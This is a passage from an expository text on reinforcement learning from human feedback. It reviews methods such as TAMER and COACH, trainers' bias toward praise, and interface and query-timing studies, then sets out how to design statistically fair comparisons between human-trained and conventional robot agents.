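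The original TAMER ignores silences, so it avoids this mistake, but weak praise can cause a similar one. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to teach a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession. They then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When the robot saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it with a single press, it drove forward. If its reward estimates were 4 for staying and 3 for moving, a single press worth 1 would give an error of 1 − 4 = −3. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate for staying would fall to 2.5, below the estimate for moving, so the robot would move.

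COACH, the method that MacGlashan and colleagues propose, uses feedback to adjust the policy directly:

θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy π, f is the feedback, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of change in θ that makes action a more likely. Praise of any strength makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. A trainer can therefore stop praising an action without undoing what the agent has learned. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the method converges to a policy that small changes can't improve.

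Real feedback only roughly fits this model. The alright dog's detour in the third round was no better or worse than its usual behaviour, so its advantage was 0, but participants gave it average feedback of −18.3. They may have been punishing the dog for failing to improve.

MacGlashan and colleagues also used COACH to teach the wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following the ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simplest but failed at the two that the trainer built up from simpler ones. The trainer was one of the researchers, and COACH, unlike TAMER, had a special reward button that credited a long stretch of past behaviour. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from treating feedback as an advantage.

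*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes another alternative, a 2013 method called Advise, which treats feedback as evidence of which action is right and combines it with the agent's own learning. But MacGlashan and colleagues point out that Advise still assumes the trainer's judgement doesn't depend on how the agent currently behaves.

### Too much praise

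Trainers also tend to give more praise than criticism. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, added up the feedback from 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in Tetris or Mountain Car. All but one had given mostly praise, and the exception had given equal amounts of praise and criticism. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game had given mostly praise.

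This generosity causes the "positive circuits" problem for an agent that adds up future praise. If the agent can go round a loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step, and γ = 0.99, then circling forever is worth

0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.99² × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50

The agent will finish the task only if finishing earns more than 50. If each key press is worth 1, the trainer would have to press "good" about 50 times at the finish. With γ = 0.5, circling is worth only 1.

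Knox and Stone tested this with the feedback models from their 19 Mountain Car trainers. New agents learned to maximise the predicted praise, using different values of the discount factor γ. At γ = 1, the agents failed to reach the top of the hill within the 400-step limit, the worst possible result, with all 19 models. At γ = 0.99, they failed with 18. Agents with a higher γ, which plan further ahead, collected more predicted praise but drove worse.

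The trainers whose feedback those models were based on had trained agents that looked only at immediate feedback, and they might have behaved differently with agents that planned ahead. So in a second experiment, 42 people trained a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, with γ set between 0 and 1 during training. Success again became rarer as γ rose. Feedback from 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one loop that would have trapped an agent with γ = 1. Trainers tried to adapt, and most of those whose agents had γ = 0.99 or higher gave more criticism than praise. One trainer at γ = 0.9 complained that only the punishment key seemed to work. But half of the mostly critical trainers still gave feedback that contained such a loop.

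TAMER's remedy is to set γ to 0, but then the trainer has to micromanage the agent. Knox and Stone instead sent the robot back to the start whenever it found the water, so that it could keep earning praise after succeeding. With this change, agents did about equally well at every γ below 1, and those that planned ahead learned more about the task. Of the 19 agents that learned the task with γ = 0.99, 18 could find the water from all ten starting squares off the usual route. When Knox and Stone blocked that route, 9 of the 19 found another way, while no agent with γ below 0.9 did. An agent that learns where the goal is, as well as the trainer's route to it, may need less supervision when conditions change.

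This worked partly because the maze was tiny enough for the software to recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per step, which is impractical in a large task. When Knox and Stone used a method that mostly updated squares near the robot, the median number of steps it took to first reach the water rose from 70 to 250. All value estimates started at 0 and most feedback was positive, so familiar squares looked better than unexplored ones, and the robot tended to stay near them.

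It isn't clear why trainers are so generous. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) examines whether a robot's appearance is one reason.

### What the trainer sees

A better display might lead people to give more feedback, or more useful feedback. In 2013, Li, Hung and colleagues tested two displays in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*. Their 51 participants could train a Tetris agent online as often as they liked for a week. One display showed how many lines the agent had cleared in each game. The other showed how uncertain the agent was about its current move, based on how different the board was from boards that had already received feedback.

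| Display | Trainers | Feedback compared with no display | Lines per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | | 926.5 |
| Performance | 16 | 165% more | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 390% more | 645.1 |

People who saw the uncertainty display gave the most feedback, but their agents had the lowest average score. Li and colleagues explain this with the saying "you get what you measure". Any feedback on an unusual board reduced the uncertainty shown, whether or not it helped the agent play. These trainers often gave feedback on boards with a tall stack in the middle, which the researchers thought was unlikely to teach the agent much.

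The displays clearly changed how much feedback people gave, but their effect on the agents is uncertain. Neither the performance group's score nor the uncertainty group's differed significantly from that of the group without a display (p = 0.267 and 0.24, respectively). Even if the performance display did help, those trainers spent 3.2 times as long to get 34% more lines.

Even without a display, the agents cleared 14 times as many lines as the 65.89 in Knox and Stone's first Tetris experiment. They used 46 features, compared with the earlier agents' 21. This supports the suspicion that the software limited the earlier agents more than the trainers did, though longer training may also have helped.

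Li and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which agents deliberately made bad moves when their trainers gave little feedback. The trainers responded with more feedback, but the agents still performed worse than ordinary TAMER agents.

Other interfaces are designed to save the trainer's time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares an interface for judging groups of behaviours with one that shows two at a time. Ten people used each interface for 21 minutes. They gave 86.7% more preferences with the group interface, which reduced the time per preference by about 46%. The trained policies had an average reward of 648 with the pairwise interface and 1,043 with the group interface, but one policy that scored more than 2,500 raised the second average considerably. The group interface produced the better policy in only seven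 of ten sessions. If the two interfaces were equally good, the group interface would still win at least seven sessions about 17% of the time.

When a person corrects a robot, the controls matter as much as the display. *ROVE* (2026) reports that humanoid robots are hard to control because a person has to manage the whole body and the fingers at once. The corrections are therefore often hesitant or wrong, and a robot that copies them can learn the same faults. ROVE learns to estimate the value of different behaviours, so the robot doesn't have to treat every correction as an expert's.

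### Paying for attention

In the total-cost formula, an agent that asks fewer questions saves money only if the trainer can do other work between them.

Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, present SPARQ, a rule for when an agent should ask its trainer for help. The agent asks if its performance gets noticeably worse or hasn't improved for a set number of steps, and then has to wait before asking again. They tested SPARQ on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube, with a program in place of the human trainer.

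| When the agent asks | Successful attempts | Share of question budget used | Reward after subtracting the cost of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |

SPARQ did as well as asking at every step while asking about half as many questions, but asking at random did just as well with slightly fewer questions than SPARQ. When the researchers subtracted their chosen penalty for each question, asking at every step gave the highest reward. The task may have been too easy for the timing of questions to matter. The agent received the cube's two coordinates and had to choose two coordinates for its hand, so the right answer was almost the same as the input. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H expect their rule to be more useful in harder tasks, but they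 haven't yet tested it on them.

Asking the trainer fewer questions could be valuable if one trainer serves several robots, but a trainer who has to wait beside a single robot costs as much as one who is constantly busy.

Asking trainers for ratings at fixed times can also produce less informative answers. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reported an experiment in a virtual-reality workshop. Participants sorted objects while a robot carried crates around them, and rated whether it kept enough distance from people and other robots. The software prompted 21 participants for a rating after every third crate, while another 23 could give a rating whenever they wanted.

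Prompted participants gave an average of 9.2 ratings each, compared with 5.2 from those who volunteered ratings, and the researchers found no clear difference in mental effort. But 93% of the prompted ratings were positive, compared with 78% of the volunteered ones, so prompted participants gave an average of about 0.6 negative ratings each and the others about 1.2. Volunteered ratings also matched participants' answers to a later questionnaire about how safe they had felt much better than prompted ratings did.

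The prompts came just after the robot finished a delivery, which may have encouraged praise. The question may also have encouraged it, because the robot always stopped before a collision, so its distance was in a sense always sufficient. Coroiu and colleagues also excluded four people who gave no ratings, although getting no feedback is one of the risks of relying on volunteers. No robot learned from the ratings, so the experiment compares the quality of the feedback but doesn't show which kind trains a better robot.

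The same paper reviews 20 studies, published from 2020 to 2025, in which people gave feedback to robots and researchers measured the effects on both the people and the robots. Ten were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants, and the larger ones didn't recruit the robots' intended users. Coroiu and colleagues conclude that human feedback alone isn't enough to produce good performance. Developers often train the robot in simulation or with synthetic feedback first, which also reduces the hours they need from people.

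### Programs in place of trainers

Researchers often use simulated trainers because they are cheap and never get bored, but results from them may not predict how well people would train. In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) compared a simulated trainer with ten volunteers on a small version of Pac-Man with 25 squares, two food pellets and one ghost. The simulated trainer was a program that had already learned to win. In each situation, it approved the action it would have taken and rejected all others.

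The agents did better with real people than with the program. The program's feedback was based on only one winning strategy, so it penalised good moves that belonged to other strategies. People sometimes gave positive feedback for moving towards the ghost to reach the food sooner, but the program seldom did.

In cart pole, the balancing task, the simulated trainer overstated how much people would help. When it commented on 1% of steps and was right 80% of the time, the agents learned considerably faster than with Q-learning alone. The researchers also asked real people to comment on about 1% of steps, but this feedback gave only a slight advantage, probably because the task was harder for them to judge. A simulated trainer can therefore make human help look either worse or better than it is.

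Simulation is still useful for measuring how accurate a trainer has to be, because researchers can set the error rate. Cart pole has two actions, so a trainer who is right half the time is no better than chance. When such a trainer gave feedback on every step, all four ways of combining feedback with reward did worse than Q-learning alone, and control sharing never settled on a policy. At 51% accuracy, reward shaping did slightly better than Q-learning. Knox and Stone had found action biasing and control sharing best. Both let the trainer influence the agent's actions directly, and Yu and colleagues found that this made them do far worse than reward shaping and Q augmentation when the trainer made many mistakes.

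The human experiments were expensive for such small tasks. Each run took 1 to 1.5 hours, which would cost $30 to $45 at the wage assumed for the glass-shelving arm's trainer. Q-learning could learn the same Pac-Man game without a trainer in about 30,000 simulated episodes. A larger version of the game would have taken about 11 times as long per run, which the researchers considered impractical for people. Advice early in training helped much more than the same kind of advice given late or spread throughout, so a trainer may be able to leave once the agent has a good start.

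A newer approach replaces the human trainer with a vision-language model, an AI system that takes both images and text as input. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), a person writes only a description of the task, the model rates the agent's behaviour, and the software learns a reward from those ratings. In *GoalLadder* (2025), a model compares situations to find those closer to the goal described in a single written instruction. The method is designed to tolerate wrong answers from the model, and its agents performed nearly as well as an agent with the true reward. That is a demanding comparison, but it doesn't show whether a human trainer would have been faster.

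*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests an automated judge with and without human help. The system, VLAC, estimates a real robot's progress from camera images and turns the estimate into a reward. On four tasks, success rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. Human guidance still helped when a program did the judging. It improved sample efficiency by a further 50%, and success reached 100% on some tasks when people guided the robot's exploration. Programs can also do some of the guiding. In *UniIntervene*, a program replaced more than half of the human corrections, and a person made the rest.

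## What a fair comparison requires

A fair test of human training needs many trainers, because they differ so much in skill, standards and patience. It also needs conventional agents developed as carefully as the human-trained ones. With the glass-shelving arm, for example, the experiment would measure how long each method takes to get the arm to 90% success and how many glasses the arm breaks before then.

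### The task and the threshold

Before training any arm, the experimenters write down the threshold, the time limit, what counts as damage and how they will analyse the results. Here the arm has ten hours to reach 90% in three consecutive tests. If they chose the threshold after seeing the learning curves, they could pick one that suits the method they prefer. In Tetris, TAMER does better than the alternative at a threshold of 50 lines but worse at 1,000.

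The conventional agent also has to be capable of the task. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) advise researchers to test a rival method on tasks where it has already done well, because its inventors presumably tuned it carefully for them. The Deep TAMER experiment instead used Bowling, a game at which conventional methods were already known to fail. If the conventional agent never reaches the threshold, the experiment can show that a trainer helps, but not how much time the trainer saves.

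Agents trained by people and agents trained by conventional reinforcement learning need the same limit on the length of an attempt. A short limit helps a stuck agent by returning it to the start. Patterson and colleagues found that one neural-network method looked much better and more consistent in Mountain Car with a limit of 200 steps than with one of 10,000. Human trainers also help stuck agents, so a short limit could hide part of their contribution.

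### Equal learners and equal tuning

The two groups should use the same learning algorithm, cameras and reward, so that the trainer is the only difference. They also need equally good settings. In *CRAX*, the set of simulated tasks with safety limits, changing one setting that controls how far a policy can move in each update raised the reward of three algorithms on one task from 25–34 to about 81. *CRAX* reports that they then beat a fourth algorithm that had been ahead.

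Researchers tend to tune their own method best, because they know it best. HIL-SERL succeeded in every trial when its inventors ran it, but in only 0% to 17% of trials on the five tasks in *ReF-HIL*, where it was the baseline for a new method. Those tasks differed from the inventors' own, and *ReF-HIL* gave every method the same 20 demonstrations and update schedule. But the same settings may not suit every method equally well. Patterson and colleagues recommend putting extra effort into the baseline, even at the risk of giving it a small advantage.

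At a minimum, each method should get the same number of trial settings, because trying more raises the best score by luck alone. If ten settings are equally good and each measurement has a standard error of 5 percentage points, the best of the ten will look about 8 points better than it is. The remedy is to rerun the best setting with new random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) warns that it is unfair to report one method's results on the seeds used for tuning and the other's on new seeds.

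Tuning is much more expensive when it needs people. Testing twenty settings with three trainers each, for an hour per trainer, takes 60 hours and costs $1,800 at the $30 hourly wage assumed earlier. A conventional agent in a simulator can try twenty settings overnight. An experimenter should therefore try the same number of settings for both methods to find out which can learn faster, or give both the same tuning budget to find out which to buy. In either case, the trainers who helped with the tuning shouldn't take part in the final test, because they have had practice and the software has been adjusted to suit them.

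### Counting the preparation

Suppose the learning curves show that the human-trained arm reaches 90% after 60 minutes and the conventional arm after 150 (these figures are invented). The trainer also spent 20 minutes practising, 10 recording demonstrations and 30 putting glasses back, so the job took two hours of a person's time. The conventional arm needed someone to put glasses back for 45 minutes.

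If the experimenters had tuned both methods on the real arm, with ten full training runs each, they would have used another 10 hours of robot time for the human-trained arm and 25 for the conventional one, far longer than the training itself in both cases. Part of the tuning is done only once, since the next task may need only small adjustments, but a trainer has to come back and teach that task too. The experimenters should therefore report robot hours and human hours separately, and distinguish hours spent once from those that recur with each task.

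### Control groups

A comparison with reward alone shows whether the trainer helped. Other groups are necessary to find out why.

| Group | What the agent gets | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | The programmed reward and no trainer | The trainer's total contribution |
| Dense reward | A reward that an engineer has written to score every step | Whether a person does better than frequent feedback from a program |
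| Demonstrations only | Recorded demonstrations, then the reward | Whether the person has to be there during training |
| Misplaced feedback | Feedback meant for another agent, or given ten seconds late | Whether the trainer's judgement matters |
| Simulated trainer | Feedback from a program that already knows the task | What human error and delay cost |

For the misplaced feedback, the software records one trainer's key presses and replays them to a different agent. That agent gets the same praise and criticism at the same moments, but the feedback is unrelated to what the agent is doing. If the agent still learns faster than with reward alone, some of the benefit comes from something other than the trainer's judgement. Perhaps the extra signals make the agent try more actions. Testing corrections this way requires a simulator, because a takeover at the wrong moment could break a real robot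 arm.

Recording the demonstrations should take as much of a person's time as watching the live training. The version of HIL-SERL without corrections had 200 demonstrations of the memory-card task. If each demonstration took ten seconds, a person could have recorded 540 in the time it took to watch the full version train.

### Tests without help, damage with it

The threshold applies to what the arm can do by itself, so the experimenters pause training every half hour and test the arm without the trainer and with learning switched off. If learning stayed on, each test would be extra training. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also tests its simulated agents without updating the policy.

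*ReF-HIL* uses a less demanding method on real robots. It plots the share of recent training attempts that the robot completed without help, so the operator's rescues can't inflate the curve. By this measure, its robots first reached 90% after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, depending on the task. But if the operator steps in when the robot would have succeeded alone, the attempt still counts as a failure, and the robot appears to learn more slowly.

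The researchers therefore also tested the final policies without an operator, 60 times per task. The robot that inserted plugs succeeded in 55 of its 60 attempts, or 91.7%. A 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 82% to 96%, so even this test doesn't establish that the true rate had reached 90%.

Damage has to be counted with the trainer present, because preventing it is part of the trainer's job. A count made without the trainer would include breakages that the trainer would have prevented. The count should run until the arm reaches the threshold, because an agent that breaks few glasses per hour can still break many if it learns slowly. It should also include glasses broken during the tests.

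A trainer can reduce damage by stopping dangerous moves or by teaching the arm to avoid them. To separate the two effects, the experiment could add a group in which a person stops dangerous moves but the software learns nothing from being stopped. If the ordinary human-trained group causes less damage than this group, the difference comes from what the arm has learned.

*ReF-HIL* measures success, human intervention and the length of attempts, but not damage. Its operators marked situations the robot couldn't recover from, so that the software could learn from them. A count of those marks for each method would have been a rough measure of damage.

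Serious accidents are too rare for an experiment of this kind. If 26 arms finish training without injuring anyone, the true risk could still be as high as 11% per arm, because

(1 − 0.11)²⁶ ≈ 0.05

The experiment can compare broken glasses, but it can't show that either method is safe around people.

### Trainers count, not episodes

When an arm makes 100 test attempts, all 100 results come from one policy and one trainer, so an unusually good trainer improves all of them. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) makes the same point about simulated agents and warns that treating each result as a separate observation understates the uncertainty. For this reason, Coroiu and colleagues analysed people and individual ratings separately in their virtual workshop.

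Let B be the variance between trainers and W the variance between attempts by the same agent. With k trainers and m attempts for each, the standard error of the average success rate is

SE = √(B/k + W/(k × m))

Suppose the average is 70% and trainers differ with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Then B is 100 and W is about 2,000.

| Trainers | Attempts per trainer | Standard error, percentage points |
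|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 25 | 3.0 |

With five trainers, collecting ten times as many attempts hardly reduces the standard error, while spreading the original 500 attempts over 20 trainers reduces it by more than a third. An analyst who treated the 500 attempts by the five trainers' agents as independent would report a standard error of only 2.0.

If a trainer teaches several arms, the analysis should average the arms' results into one result for that trainer. In the conventional group, each complete training run counts as one result.

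### How many trainers

The number depends on how large a difference the experimenters want to detect. They usually express it as a standardised difference d, the gap between the group averages divided by the standard deviation within a group. If training times have a standard deviation of 50 minutes, a gap of 40 minutes gives d = 0.8. The number needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

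The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The formula gives 25 per group for d = 0.8 and 63 for d = 0.5. The experimenters must also estimate the standard deviation from their data, which raises these figures to about 26 and 64.

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) explain how to calculate the number of runs needed to compare reinforcement learning algorithms. They warn that the calculated error rates can be wrong when the data don't fit the statistical test's assumptions. That is a real risk here, because a few arms may learn nothing and skew the results.

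Simulated conventional runs are easy to add, so the groups don't have to be equal. If the spread is similar in both, 16 trainers and 64 conventional runs have about the same power as 26 of each. Comparing the human-trained group with all five control groups requires more results. A simple correction divides the 5% significance level by five, and each group then needs about 39 results for d = 0.8. Fewer are needed if the comparison with reward alone is the main test and the other groups are used to help explain the result.

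Most experiments in reinforcement learning are much smaller, even without human trainers. A 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls a result from one seed an anecdote. Three runs per method aren't much better. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so, as *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) points out, its test can't give a p-value below 1/20, or 0.05. The p-value is that low only when all three runs of one method beat all three of the other.

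*CRAX* measures how quickly the uncertainty shrinks as seeds are added. On its easiest level, the margin of error was about 90% of the average score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it shrank little after that. But three runs can also agree by luck, and on two of the eight tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 did.

Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and say that even 30 can be too few. In one of their examples, about 5% of agents failed badly. Ten runs would miss such failures about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), making the method look better and more reliable than it is. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, tested bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the results many times. It concluded that they can't be trusted with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm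 and task.

Researchers can often do a hundred simulated runs. A hundred trainers working two hours each would cost $6,000 in wages and, on a real arm, need 200 hours of robot time. Twenty-six trainers are a reasonable compromise for detecting a large difference in averages, but too few to learn much about rare failures.

A company that hires one trainer may care less about the average than about how bad that trainer might be. Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals for such questions. A tolerance interval shows the range that covers a given share of trainers, say 90%, and it stays wide if trainers differ widely, even when many take part. This differs from a confidence interval, which shows where the average probably lies and shrinks as more trainers take part.

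### Runs that never reach the threshold

Some arms won't reach 90% before the experiment ends. A fair comparison has to account for them, even though they have no time to threshold to average. Suppose five people each train an arm for up to ten hours. Three arms reach the threshold, after 2, 3 and 5 hours. One trainer has to leave after 3.5 hours with the arm still below the threshold, and the remaining arm is still below it at ten hours.

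If the experimenters drop the two unfinished runs, the median time is 3 hours. A survival curve keeps them. Doctors use such curves to show how many patients are still alive at each point after a treatment. Here the curve shows the share of arms that haven't yet reached the threshold. Each time an arm gets there, the analyst multiplies the share by the fraction of arms still in training that did not:

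| Hours | Arms still in training | What happens | Share not yet at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | One reaches it | 4/5 = 80% |
| 3 | 4 | One reaches it | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 3.5 | 3 | One trainer leaves | 60% |
| 5 | 2 | One reaches it | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
| 10 | 1 | Time runs out | 30% |

The share first falls below half at 5 hours, so the median is 5 hours. If five conventional arms had all taken 4 hours, the human-trained arms would be an hour slower by the survival curve, but dropping the unfinished runs would make them look an hour faster.

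The calculation assumes that the trainer who left had an ordinary arm. If the trainer gave up because the arm was hopeless, that arm should count as still unfinished at ten hours, and the final share rises from 30% to 40%. Experimenters therefore have to record why people leave. They should also keep trainers who give no feedback, because some of the people a company hires will give none either.

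Dropping failed runs can also hide a method's worst behaviour. Patterson and colleagues describe how some agents trained with DQN, a standard deep learning algorithm, learned to jump off a cliff in every episode. Some statistics discard the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging, which would remove these agents.

The share of runs that finish also needs a confidence interval. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) calculates that when all 50 of its runs reach a goal, the chance that a new run will do so could still be as low as 93%. By the same formula, if only five runs are made and all succeed, the chance could be as low as 57%.

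*GUIDE* comes close to a survival analysis. For each of several scores, it plots the percentage of its 50 trainers whose agents had reached that score by a given time, and trainers whose agents fell short stay in the total. In the maze games, more trainers had agents that reached these scores with GUIDE than with the updated Deep TAMER. The plots leave out the conventional agents, so they can't show whether having a trainer made success more likely.

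### Four studies against the requirements

*GUIDE* has enough trainers for this kind of experiment but doesn't count damage. HACO, the driving method in which a person takes the wheel, counts crashes but has only one trainer per experiment. For HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues report that training didn't damage the delicate motherboard parts and that the assembled computer started up afterwards.

| Requirement | TAMER in Mountain Car | GUIDE | HIL-SERL | HACO |
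|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a threshold | Compares total reward | Several score levels | Gives total training hours | Gives success after 30,000 steps |
| Same learner without a trainer | Similar learner, same features | Yes | Yes, on three tasks | No, different algorithms |
| Preparation | Leaves out practice and tuning | Researchers set the feedback delay beforehand | Includes resets and pauses | Gives 50 minutes of training |
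| Controls besides reward alone | None | Dense reward, Deep TAMER | Demonstrations, imitation | Constrained methods |
| Tests without help | Trainer present but unable to take over | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harm during training | Lost time only | Not counted | Motherboard parts undamaged | Crashes counted |
| Sample | 19 trainers | 50 trainers | 100 trials per task | One trainer per experiment |
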